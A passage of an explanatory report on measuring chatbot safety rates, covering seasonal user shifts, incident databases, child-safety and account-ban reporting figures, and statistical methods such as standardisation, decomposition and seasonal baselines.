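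The correlations don't show how much it would rise. A classifier may flag both sides of a conversation because of its subject, for example when someone asks for advice about an abusive message and the chatbot quotes it. People also choose which conversations to share, and may leave out the most embarrassing ones.

### Does distress follow the school year?

OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users, described earlier, come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether distress changes between term and summer. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that, with more than 800 million weekly users, the estimates correspond to 1.2 million people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

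Young people in the United States make more emergency visits for some mental health conditions during the school year than in summer. *Seasonal Trends in Emergency Department Visits for Mental and Behavioral Health Conditions* (Radhakrishnan, Carey and colleagues, 2023) used records from 1,919 facilities between January 2018 and June 2023. In the summer of 2018, children aged 10 to 14 made about 630 emergency visits a week for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. This rose to about 1,130 a week in the autumn term and 1,280 in the spring. Visits fell briefly around the winter holidays every year. Visits for depression followed a similar pattern, as did visits for both conditions among people aged 15 to 17.

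Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that visits were up to twice as high in term as in summer. For suicidal thoughts and self-harm at ages 10 to 14, the doubling was in the share of all emergency visits, and it comes from spring 2020, as the pandemic began. The number of these visits was only about 11% higher than in the previous summer, which implies that total emergency visits in this age group were about 45% lower. In the other school terms, the share was 1.13 to 1.52 times its summer level. A chatbot's crude rate can rise sharply in the same way, when other use falls.

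Kim, Krause and Lane (2023), in *Trends and Seasonality of Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations for Suicidality*, provide a useful check because they measured how often these events occurred, rather than their share of all visits. Among 73,123 emergency visits and hospital stays, monthly rates before the pandemic were typically higher during the school year. They were much lower in spring 2020, when schools closed. If the usual spring peak came from the weather or day length, closing the schools shouldn't have affected it. But the pandemic may also have kept families away from hospitals, so the drop isn't conclusive evidence that school causes the peak.

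School could also affect who gets help rather than who is distressed. A teacher may notice that a child is in trouble and send her to hospital, but not during the summer holidays. *Childhood Suicide Risk in the Emergency Department* found that children's suicide-related visits were concentrated on weekdays and in school months, but the data couldn't show which visits began with a referral from school. Teenagers don't need a referral to use a chatbot, and one who is just as unhappy in summer but has nobody at school to talk to might use it more.

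Adults may have a different pattern from teenagers. The same paper cites research in which hospital admissions for suicide and self-inflicted injury were highest in summer and at weekends. On a service with mostly adult users, the adult pattern could hide or outweigh the teenage one.

Suppose teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's weekly users in term and 5% in summer (all figures here are invented). In term, 0.30% of them show signs of suicidal planning, and in summer 0.20% do, compared with 0.14% of everyone else all year. The overall rate then falls from 0.156% to 0.143%, a drop of about 8%, while the teenagers' own rate falls by a third. A company that published only the overall rate would hide most of the change among teenagers.

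Separate figures for teenagers would make it much easier to see whether their distress on ChatGPT follows the school year. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) noted in October that OpenAI had released its first report on teen use. Later editions of that report could show whether this happens if they give monthly rates and keep the same definitions.

### Which links are measured and which are inferred?

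Researchers have measured most of the steps by which the calendar could affect a safety rate, but using different data. Company logs show that what people use models for changes with school terms and weekends. Sharma and colleagues found that potential harm differs widely between topics. The replays and Kireyev's refusal data show that an unchanged model's rates can more than double when its conversations change.

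The claim that the calendar causes changes of this size is inferred. Christmas could explain the timing of the change in ChatGPT's conversations, but so could the release of GPT-5.2. The seasonal pattern in young people's distress comes from hospital data, and there are good reasons to think that chatbot data might differ.

To measure how seasonal changes in users affect a safety rate, a company would have to follow that rate on one service for at least two years, broken down by type of user. None of the company publications cited here does this. Williams and colleagues come closest, with plots of weekly rates for three ChatGPT models, but these end after about six months.

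## What can incident counts and enforcement reports show?

People outside AI companies rarely see weekly safety rates. They mostly see counts, such as the number of AI incidents in a public database or the number of accounts a company banned in six months. These counts usually have no denominator, and they depend on how people notice, report and classify each case.

### From an event to an entry

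Suppose that on 20 December a lawyer files a brief citing court cases that a chatbot invented. The opposing lawyer notices on 8 January, after the holidays. In February a judge reprimands the first lawyer, and a local newspaper covers the story. A reader sends the article to an incident database, and in March an editor accepts it as an incident.

The time of year can affect each of these steps. Lawyers have more chances to make this mistake in months when they file more briefs. Errors can go unnoticed while offices are closed, a newspaper with half its staff on holiday may skip a minor story, and editors also take holidays. These effects are plausible, but how much they change AI incident counts is unknown.

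The choice of date also matters. The same brief could count as an incident for December, January, February or March.

### How two public databases collect and date incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by human editors, held more than 750 incidents backed by over 3,000 reports by September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm implicating an AI system. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened much the same way without the AI. The invented court cases become an incident when the lawyer files them, but a draft that a colleague corrects in time usually doesn't count.

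The guide tells editors to use the date of the event itself, which here is 20 December. If they can't establish that date, they can use the date of a lawsuit or the first public report, and as a last resort the date of the article. Kate Perkins, a volunteer editor, says on the AI Incident Database's website that finding the first date of harm can take a lot of time.

Event dates are the best choice for studying seasons, because delays in noticing and reporting don't move an incident to another month. But counts for recent months will be too low, because some incidents haven't been entered yet. Suppose 60 incidents happen every month, and editors have entered a third of them after one month, half after two months and two thirds after three. At the start of January, the database would show 40 incidents for October, 30 for November and 20 for December, so incidents would seem to have halved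 since October.

A fairer comparison would use the counts for December and the previous December, each as it stood early the following January. This requires saved copies of the database and editors who worked at about the same speed in both years. Atherton and McGregor also warn that merging duplicate names can change a company's totals even when there are no new incidents.

The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, groups them into events, and then uses language models to pick out AI incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. The page gives two figures for the yield, around 10 a day and 30 a day, which would be about 3,650 or 11,000 a year.

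Editors' holidays should hardly affect this count, but the count depends entirely on what newspapers print. The system adds articles to an event for up to four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to become separate events. If the newspaper covers the judge's reprimand in February and an appeal in May, the monitor may record two events, neither in December. A busy month in the courts could look like a rise in new incidents.

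The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques with language models. It has been relabelling the earlier entries, but until it finishes, differences between autumn 2023 and autumn 2025 may partly reflect the change in method.

Neither database adjusts its counts for how much people use AI. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present the counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. The AI Incident Database's website cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970, but chatbots have no public equivalent of passenger miles. Atherton and McGregor also expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries and English-language news, so American holidays probably affect its totals more than Brazilian ones do.

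Researchers can work around the missing denominator by studying the share of incidents of each type. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* does this for 14 themes in the OECD's data, and MIT does it for the AI Incident Database. If newspapers cover every kind of AI incident half as much in August, the shares stay the same. But shares can't show whether incidents became more or less common. MIT reports that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, which could mean that other kinds grew faster.

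### When is a rise more than chance?

Suppose a database records 20 incidents in August and 30 in September. The ratio is 1.5, which sounds like a large increase. If incidents happen independently of one another, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√(1/20 + 1/30) ≈ 0.29.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so we divide and multiply the ratio by about 1.76 to get a range of 0.85 to 2.6. The underlying rate could have fallen by 15%, or it could have more than doubled. We therefore can't conclude from these two months that the rate changed, let alone whether the students or a new model caused the change.

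Larger counts make it easier to detect a change, but only slowly. A 50% rise can be distinguished from no change once the counts reach about 40 incidents followed by 60. For a 30% rise, like the one in the September example, the counts would have to be about 100 and 130.

The calculation fails if one cause produces many entries. Suppose every underlying event leads to five entries, because five victims each file a report. The 20 and 30 entries then come from only four and six events. The same formula gives a standard error of about 0.65 and an interval from roughly 0.4 to 5.3. (The approximation is crude for such small numbers.)

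A single campaign can also distort the count. If one group of scammers accounts for 11 of September's 30 entries, all other entries fell from 20 to 19. Atherton and McGregor let editors record a coordinated campaign as one incident and add a separate entry for a part that is useful on its own, but they discourage a new entry for every post or target. This limits the distortion, but the count still depends partly on how editors divide a campaign.

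Reports to the authorities can be even less independent. US companies must report to the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) any child sexual abuse material they become aware of. NCMEC received 485,000 reports marked as related to generative AI in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Newspapers described a flood of AI-generated images.

Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that 380,000 of those 485,000 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned its training data for known images. According to Amazon, none of its reports involved AI-generated material. It had also set its scanner to flag too much, so many were false alarms. If the 485,000 reports had been independent, chance would typically move the total by only about 700, or 0.14%, but one company's decision to scan its data produced 78% of them.

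NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI over the whole year, including more than 1.1 million from Amazon. About 182,000 of the rest involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

### Comparing the same half of two years

Companies usually publish enforcement figures every six months, which hides most seasonal changes. Suppose a company makes 100 reports a month, except in July and August, when it makes 60 in each. The total is 600 for the first half of the year and 520 for the second, so a 40% summer drop appears as a drop of only 13%.

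Comparing the same half of two years removes a season that repeats exactly. The count is roughly

users × cases per user × share of cases found and reported × seasonal factor.

The seasonal factor cancels out when an analyst divides one January–June total by another. The other three factors don't.

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC provide a real time series. The 2024 figures come from Singh's *OpenAI Reports Record Surge in Child Exploitation Flags for 2025* (2025), the 2025 figures from OpenAI's child-safety report for the half-year they cover, and the 2026 figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

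| January–June | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports rose 79-fold, but pieces of content rose only 23-fold, so OpenAI must have changed how it grouped content into reports or found a different kind of case. Neither figure measures the number of offenders, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image.

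A seasonal pattern that repeats every year can't explain any of this rise, and user growth explains only part of it. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a WIRED story from December 2025, says that ChatGPT's weekly users had grown about fourfold in a year. Adjusted for that growth, reports per user rose roughly 20-fold, and pieces of content per user rose roughly sixfold. OpenAI told WIRED that it had expanded its capacity to review reports and that more of its products accepted images. Both changes would increase the count even if users behaved as before.

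Reports rose 69% from 2025 to 2026. If the number of users grew by more than that, reports per user fell. OpenAI's page doesn't list user numbers with the report counts, so readers can't check whether this happened.

The next comparison will also be difficult. OpenAI announced a new image classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* on 16 November 2026. OpenAI estimates that it would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The number of reports may barely change if human reviewers already remove the false alarms, but it could fall sharply if they don't. ChatGPT will also start warning people who look for child sexual abuse material and pausing their accounts for 24 hours, which may prevent some repeat attempts.

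When reports rise after a company adds a detection tool, it is worth checking how many came from that tool. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, when its page mentioned only hash matching, which compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known images. A year later, it sent 15,079 reports. Its page now also lists a classifier for images nobody has catalogued before, but the classifier produced only 2,018 of those reports, so it explains little of the rise. Hash matching produced 12,614, about 20 times the earlier total, although part of the increase could come from the switch from counting pieces of content to counting reports.

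Changes in the law can have similar effects. NCMEC received 323% more reports of child sex trafficking in 2025 than in 2024, across all kinds of online service. It attributes the rise partly to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that first required companies to report such cases.

### What do account bans measure?

Anthropic's ban figures now cover four half-years. The table repeats the totals given earlier and adds Anthropic's figures for late 2024 and the number of appeals.

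| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

A stable seasonal pattern combined with steady growth can't explain these ban totals. Bans rose 32% from the second half of 2024 to the second half of 2025, but 17-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. The totals through 2025 could have looked seasonal, with more bans in the second half of each year and some growth overall.

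The wording of Anthropic's page also changed. In early 2025, it mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy. Since the update for late 2025, it has also mentioned the terms of service and the policy on which countries the company serves. If Anthropic also changed what it counts, a person who breaks no safety rule but signs up from an unsupported country now adds to the total. But the wording was the same for the last two periods, so the change in wording can't explain the jump from 1.45 million to 11.4 million.

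About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal in both of those periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled in Anthropic's latest figures. If misuse had increased but Anthropic had detected and judged it in the same way, that share should have stayed about the same. Enforcement therefore probably changed. For example, a new detection system may have made more mistakes, or the appeals process may have become more lenient. Some appeals also concern bans from the previous period. These figures don't measure how many people misused Claude.

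### What drug safety does about missing denominators

Drug regulators have worked with this kind of data for decades. Doctors, patients and companies send them spontaneous reports of suspected side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration warns that nobody can use these reports alone to calculate how common a side effect is, because many cases go unreported and the reports don't show how many people took the drug.

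Publicity can greatly increase reporting. In 2007, a new version of the thyroid drug Eltroxin, with the same active ingredient but different inactive ones, went on sale in New Zealand. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie reported in the *BMJ* in 2009 that regulators had received 14 reports of side effects in 30 years, and then more than 1,400 in 18 months. Reporting was highest in the areas with the most intense media coverage. Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets, but a true 2,000-fold rise in the rate of side effects is very unlikely.

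News about AI could do the same. If a widely reported lawsuit over a chatbot's advice began in September, people might report older cases in the following weeks, just as students returned and a new model came out.

Drug safety analysts often use a *proportional reporting ratio*, which compares the types of report that different drugs receive. Suppose 30 of 200 incident reports about one chatbot involve self-harm (15%), compared with 50 of 1,000 about all others (5%). The ratio is 3, and analysts can calculate it without usage figures. If publicity doubled every kind of report, the ratio would stay the same. But it would rise if the publicity were about self-harm involving that chatbot, or if the chatbot had more teenage users. Regulators treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate rather than as a measure of risk.

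### What the law requires

Laws on AI incidents set deadlines for reporting but don't require developers to report how much their models are used. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers extreme events, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. A report must give the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

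Such events should be rare, so the counts will probably be too small to show a seasonal pattern. California also plans to publish its summary only once a year. Because the reporting deadlines run from discovery, an incident that happens in late December but isn't noticed by engineers until 4 January could be reported to the state as late as 19 January.

The EU AI Act covers a wider range of harm. Its rules on *post-market monitoring* require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. They must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them, or within 10 days if someone has died. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. A monitoring plan could include usage figures, but the Act doesn't specifically require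 them alongside incident counts.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU every six months. Anthropic reports under this law for some features of Claude.ai. But these figures are a poor denominator for worldwide bans because they cover only some features in one region, and averaging over six months hides changes in user numbers during the school year.

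EU drug law requires drug companies' periodic safety reports to include sales volumes and an estimate of how many people took the drug.

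## How can a rate be adjusted for a changed user mix?

A town with many old people has a higher death rate than a town full of students, even if people of the same age are equally healthy in both. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace the usual solution to London in 1843–44. The reformer Edwin Chadwick had compared districts by the average age at which people died. The actuary F. G. P. Neison objected that the districts had populations of different ages, and proposed two corrections. One applies each district's death rates by age to a single shared population (direct standardisation), and the other applies a single shared set of death rates by age to each district's population (indirect standardisation). A monitoring team can use both methods, with months in place of districts and kinds of use in place of ages.

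The correction can be large. *Indirect standardization* (Gianicolo, Blettner and Stang, 2026) compares stomach cancer among men in Cali, Colombia, and in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The crude rates were 21.5 and 22.9 cases per 100,000 a year, respectively, but men in Cali had the higher rate in every age group from 20 upwards. Cali's crude rate was lower because only about 10% of its men were 60 or older, compared with 24% in the German state. With the same age structure, Cali's rate was 1.91 times as high.

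### Direct standardisation

To standardise directly, an analyst picks one user mix as the standard and applies every period's group rates to it:

standardised rate = sum over groups of (standard share × rate in the group).

The table continues the earlier example, in which a safeguard cut every group's invented misuse rate by 5% between November and February while the user mix changed. Rates are flags per 10,000 conversations, and some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

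| Use | Share, November | Share, February | Rate, November | Rate, February | February rate × November share | November rate × February share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 46% | 46% | 2 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Personal | 35% | 42% | 12 | 11.4 | 3.99 | 5.04 |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% | 4 | 3.8 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| All traffic | 100% | 100% | 5.88 | 6.12 | **5.59** | **6.44** |

With November's user mix as the standard, February's adjusted rate is 5.59, which is 5% lower than November's rate, although the crude rate rose by 4%. The adjusted rate is an estimate of what February's rate would have been if the user mix had stayed the same.

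### Indirect standardisation

The last column of the table reverses the calculation by applying November's group rates to February's user mix. At those rates, the grader would have flagged 6.44 of every 10,000 conversations in February. It actually flagged 6.12, which is 5% fewer (6.12/6.44 = 0.95).

Gianicolo and colleagues point out that the two methods are the same calculation with different weights. Here, the direct method weights the group rates by November's mix, and the indirect method weights them by February's. The methods agree in this example because the rate fell by the same proportion in every group, so any weights would give the same ratio.

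The indirect method needs less data because the team only has to know February's total number of flags, not how many came from each group. This helps if the grader's flags come from one system and the labels for work, personal use and coursework come from another.

Indirect standardisation also works better with small groups. *Spatial Pattern Detection of Tuberculosis*, a study of a Thai province, used it because there were so few cases that directly standardised rates might have been unstable. A chatbot's summer data can have the same problem. Suppose a sample of 20,000 conversations contains only 400 about coursework, which has a weight of 19% in the standard mix. One flag among those 400 is a rate of 25 per 10,000. With February's rates for the other two groups, the directly standardised rate would be 4.9 per 10,000 if the grader flagged none of the 400 and 9.6 if it flagged one. That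 one flag would raise the indirect ratio by only about 7%.

Neither method removes the effects of chance. The standard error of an indirect ratio is roughly the square root of the observed count, divided by the expected count. In a sample of 100,000 February conversations, the grader would flag about 61, compared with 64 expected. The ratio is 0.95 with a standard error of 0.12, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.71 to 1.19. The team would need more than two million conversations to distinguish a 5% fall from no change, even if it knew November's rates exactly.

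The indirect method has a serious flaw when a team compares several months, because each month's ratio uses different weights. The British statistician Udny Yule criticised the method for this in 1934. If a new filter halves the coursework rate from 4 to 2 and the other rates stay at their November level, the ratio of observed to expected flags is 6.20/6.44, or 0.96, in a month with February's mix and 5.50/5.88, or 0.94, in a month with November's mix. The second month looks safer, although every group has the same rate in both. For a monthly chart, the team should therefore use direct standardisation with one fixed mix and merge groups that are too small to give stable rates.

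### Splitting a change into two parts

A team may also want to know how much of a change came from the user mix. The American sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for this in 1955. Write *a* and *r* for a group's share and rate in November, and *a′* and *r′* for the same figures in February. The group's contribution to the crude rate changes by *a′r′* − *ar*, and multiplying out the brackets shows that

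*a′r′* − *ar* = (*a′* − *a*) × (*r* + *r′*)/2 + (*r′* − *r*) × (*a* + *a′*)/2.

The first term is the change in a group's share multiplied by its average rate, and the second is the change in its rate multiplied by its average share. Adding up the first terms over all groups gives the mix effect, and adding up the second terms gives the within-group effect.

In the example, only the shares of personal use and coursework changed, so the mix effect is 0.07 × 11.7 − 0.07 × 3.9, or +0.55. The within-group effect is −0.1 × 0.46 for work, −0.6 × 0.385 for personal use and −0.2 × 0.155 for coursework, which adds up to −0.31. The two effects sum to the observed change of +0.24.

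Averaging the two months' shares and rates splits the change into exactly two parts, as *Decomposing Wage Stagnation* (2026) does for changes in average wages. An analyst could instead use only November's shares and rates. The mix effect is then +0.56 and the within-group effect is −0.29, which leaves a remainder of −0.03, called the interaction, because the shares and rates changed together. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports the interaction as a third component. It is small here, but it can be large if the shares and rates both change a lot.

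Web analysts do a similar calculation when the share of an online shop's visitors who buy something falls. More visitors may have come on phones, where people tend to buy less often, or phone and computer users may each have bought less often than before. Analysts often call the first the mix effect and the second the rate effect.

Analysts also like to list how much each group contributed, which is easy to get wrong. Coursework has a below-average misuse rate, so a fall in its share pushes the crude rate up. Yet in the formula above, its contribution to the mix effect is −0.27, as if the fall had pushed the rate down. To fix this, they can subtract the overall average rate, about 6.0, from each group's rate before multiplying by the change in share. Personal use then contributes +0.40 and coursework +0.15. The total is still 0.55, because the changes in share add up to zero.

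### Adjusting for many characteristics

A table that divides conversations into three kinds of use has only three cells, but also dividing them by 50 countries, free or paid plan, and weekday or weekend makes 600 cells, many of them almost empty. Statisticians have several ways to deal with this, most of which give each conversation a weight.

*Post-stratification* gives every conversation in a cell the weight

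target share of the cell / actual share of the cell.

To make February's mix of conversations match November's, each personal conversation gets a weight of 35/42, or 0.83, each coursework conversation gets 19/12, or 1.58, and each work conversation keeps a weight of 1. The weighted misuse rate is 5.59, the same as under direct standardisation. This weighting is called post-stratification, and survey researchers mostly use it to make a sample match a known population. A team can reuse the same weights for the refusal rate or any other measure.

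*Raking* needs only the total for each characteristic, such as the share of coursework and the share of free accounts. It doesn't need the share of free accounts within coursework. Suppose 20 of 100 sampled conversations are about coursework, 10 of them from free accounts, and 30 of the other 80 are from free accounts. The targets are 30% coursework and 50% free accounts. The analyst first multiplies the coursework conversations by 1.5 and the others by 0.875, which makes coursework 30% but leaves free accounts at about 41%. The analyst then scales free and paid accounts to 50% each, which raises coursework to about 31%. Repeating the two steps brings both totals to their targets. But raking can't correct a change in how the characteristics combine. If students on free accounts attempt misuse especially often and their share has grown, the adjusted rate could still be too high even though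 both totals match.

*Inverse-probability weighting* replaces the cells with a statistical model. The analyst pools equal numbers of conversations from both months and estimates the probability *p* that a conversation with given characteristics comes from February. Each February conversation then gets the weight (1 − *p*)/*p*. For personal use, *p* is 42/(42 + 35), so the weight is again 0.83. With only a few groups, the result is the same as before. But the model can handle dozens of characteristics, including continuous ones such as the age of an account. It can also be wrong, for instance if it doesn't account for students behaving differently at weekends.

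Another option, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, is a regression-based version of Kitagawa's method that estimates how much of a change each characteristic accounts for. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, the decomposition's explained part would closely match Kitagawa's mix effect if the regression had a separate term for every cell.

Large weights make a rate less precise. A common rule of thumb estimates the size of an unweighted sample with about the same precision by dividing the square of the weights' sum by the sum of their squares. For February's weights, this is 95% of the actual sample size. If coursework had fallen to 2% of traffic, with work at 50% and personal use at 48%, it would be about 40%.

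Weighting can't adjust for a kind of use that didn't exist in November. If the company added image editing in January, *p* is 1 for those conversations and their weight is zero, so the adjusted rate leaves them out. For models that make predictions, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares the old and new error rates only on a mix of cases that both periods contain, and attributes the rest of the change to the difference in cases. A safety team could do the same and report the misuse rate for image editing separately.

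### Which mix should be the standard?

The choice of standard doesn't matter if the rate changes by the same proportion in every group. Otherwise, it can reverse the result. Suppose the misuse rate falls from 12 to 11 in personal use, rises from 4 to 6.5 in coursework, and stays at 2 in work. With November's mix as the standard, the overall rate rises by 2%, from 5.88 to 6.01. With February's mix, it falls by 2%, from 6.44 to 6.32. Both calculations are correct, because the change made users less likely to attempt misuse in personal use and more likely to attempt it in coursework.

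Health statistics have had the same problem. *Age Standardization in Health Statistics* (Katanoda, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean region that had the country's highest breast cancer rate when rates were adjusted to the population of 2000, but came 12th when they were adjusted to the older population of 2020. *How do world and European standard populations impact burden of disease studies?* found that adjusting Scottish rates to a European standard left diseases in much the same order as the crude rates did, while adjusting them to a world standard changed the order considerably.

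This is a good reason to choose a standard close to the service's actual mix. For a chatbot, the average mix over a full year would be better than November's, because it includes both term and holidays. The team should choose the standard before looking at the results, so that it can't pick whichever one makes a new model look safest.

A standard also goes out of date. The International Agency for Research on Cancer still uses a world population from the 1960s, partly because it found that a newer one gave similar ratios between countries. A chatbot's user mix changes much faster than a population ages, so a team might need a new standard every year or two. It should then recalculate its old figures, as Korea's cancer registry did for more than two decades of data, so that the switch isn't mistaken for a change in safety.

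### When the groups are wrong or incomplete

Companies often don't know which users are students, so they infer it from conversations, and a modest number of wrong labels can undo most of the adjustment. In the version of the example without the safeguard, the change in user mix alone raised the crude rate from 5.88 to 6.44. A perfect adjustment would bring February's rate back to 5.88. But if the labeller marks a fifth of personal conversations as coursework and a fifth of coursework conversations as personal, the adjusted rate is 6.28, and the adjustment removes only 28% of the mix effect. It falls short because the wrong labels make the shift in mix look smaller than it was and the two groups' misuse rates look more alike than they are.

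Asking users directly avoids some of these errors. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paired people's ChatGPT histories with their self-reported age and gender. But at the example's rate of about 6 per 10,000, their dataset would contain only about 120 flags.

The model can also influence the labels. If a new model responds to a homework question by asking how the student is coping with exams, the labeller may count the conversation as personal. The coursework share then falls even though the student asked the same question. Labelling only the user's first message keeps the model's replies in that conversation from affecting the label, but the first message can still depend on what the user has learned to expect from the model.

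Privacy rules limit how finely a company can divide its users. In its study of usage by country in August 2025, Anthropic required at least 15 conversations and 5 accounts for any combination of country and task, and at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts for clusters of similar requests. Even a group of 500 conversations is too small to measure a rare safety problem. At a rate of 6 flags per 10,000 conversations, it would usually contain no flags, and a group would need about 17,000 conversations to have an expected count of ten. Merging small groups into an "other" category protects privacy and makes the rates less noisy, but the mix within that category can change unnoticed.

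Important differences can remain inside the groups even when every label is right. Keiding and Clayton describe an example published by the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard in 1882. Between 1815 and 1870, 341 of the Danish doctors he studied died. From their ages and national death rates, he expected 301 deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But many doctors lived in Copenhagen and other towns, where death rates were higher. When he also accounted for where they lived, he expected 392 deaths, and the doctors looked healthier than their neighbours.

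Westergaard advised statisticians to keep dividing the data until further divisions no longer change the result. This is a useful check, but it can't reveal the effect of something nobody recorded. A stable result can also change again. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap shrank to 3 points when it compared people doing the same task, then grew to 4 when it also adjusted for model, type of use and country. (These figures measure whether conversations succeeded, not safety.)

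### When the new model changes the mix

A new model can change the user mix. When it does, standardising by kind of use over-adjusts the rate, because it removes part of the release's effect.

Suppose the safeguard in the example was released with a new model, and the model caused three of the seven percentage points that moved from coursework to personal use. The release then raised the misuse rate by about 0.23 through the change in mix. Its total effect on the rate is −0.31 + 0.23, or about −0.07 when calculated from unrounded figures, so the release reduced misuse much less than the adjusted rate suggests. If the model caused all seven points, the release increased the rate by 0.24.

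The usual rule is to adjust for things that could have caused the outcome, but not for things that the change being studied has affected. Keiding and Clayton credit Edward Simpson with showing why you can't tell the two apart from the numbers alone. He imagined a pack of cards that a baby had played with, leaving the red cards and the court cards dirtier than the rest. In the full pack, red cards are no more likely than black ones to be court cards. If someone sorts the pack into clean and dirty piles, colour and rank appear to be related within each pile. The same table could come from a medical trial, with men and women in place of clean and dirty cards, and then it would be right to compare within each sex.

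Using data from Claude, Sharma and colleagues compared each topic's monthly share of user-rated conversations with its monthly rate of moderate or severe potential for harm. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health, which was more common in months when its conversations were riskier, and −0.92 for software development. Both correlations come from only about 14 months in which many of these shares and rates were rising or falling steadily, so they don't show that one caused the other. But if a new model made people more willing to confide in it, the share of mental health conversations and their rate of potential harm would both rise, and a Kitagawa decomposition would attribute the rise in share to a change in users.

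It is safer to adjust for characteristics that were fixed before the release, such as a user's country, sign-up date and main use in the previous term. The new model can't have changed these for existing users, although it can affect which of them stay and which new people join.

### Publishing both rates

A company should publish the crude and adjusted rates side by side. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* recommends crude rates for setting priorities within an area and standardised rates for comparing areas or following changes over time. For a chatbot, a team can use the crude rate of 6.12 to estimate how many flagged conversations to expect in February, while the adjusted rate of 5.59 is better evidence on whether the safeguard worked. Readers can then see how much the result depends on the adjustment. If the two rates move in opposite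 directions, as they do here, readers should check how the company defined its groups before accepting either explanation.

The company should also publish the standard mix and the rate in each large group, because an adjusted rate can fall while the rate in one group rises. For example, the age-adjusted death rate from colorectal cancer among American men aged 30 and over fell between 2000 and 2023, though more slowly towards the end. Katanoda and colleagues found that the rate among men aged 30 to 54 had been rising since 2005.

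## How can the calendar be removed from a series over time?

Standardisation needs a label for every conversation, such as work or coursework, but an analyst without those labels can still use the dates. If the misuse rate has risen by about 30% every September for years, another 30% rise this September is weak evidence that a new model caused it, even if the analyst doesn't know who the users are. Epidemiologists have used this reasoning for decades to detect outbreaks of seasonal diseases.

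### Outbreaks on top of a yearly cycle

In 1963, the American statistician Robert Serfling published a way to estimate how many people die in flu epidemics. He worked out how many deaths from pneumonia and flu there would have been without an epidemic, and subtracted this baseline from the actual number. In its simplest form, the baseline for week *t* is

expected deaths = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × sin(2π*t*/52) + *d* × cos(2π*t*/52).

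The first two terms make a straight line, which follows slow changes such as population growth. The sine and cosine together make a wave that repeats every year, and the data determine its height and the week in which it peaks. *Estimating the burden of influenza-attributable severe acute respiratory infections*, a study of French hospitals, adds a second pair that repeats every six months, so the winter peak can be narrower than the summer trough.

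The analyst has to keep epidemics out of the baseline, or they would count as normal. The French study removed the epidemic weeks before fitting the curve, while *Pandemic Paradox*, a study of flu deaths, fitted its curve only to data from May to October. Any week above the upper 95% limit of the baseline then counts as an epidemic week. In ten years of Ecuadorian data, *Reconstructing severe acute respiratory infection dynamics from ICD-10 hospital discharge data* found 50 such weeks out of 522, with about 77,000 more hospital discharges than the baseline.

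Paddy Farrington and colleagues published another method in 1996, for the laboratory reports that health officials in England and Wales check every week. It compares this week's count with the same time of year in the previous five years. The original version used a seven-week window in each year, or about 35 earlier weeks in all. From these it calculates an expected count and a limit that an ordinary week should exceed only about once in 200. The exceedance score is

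(observed count − expected count) / (limit − expected count),

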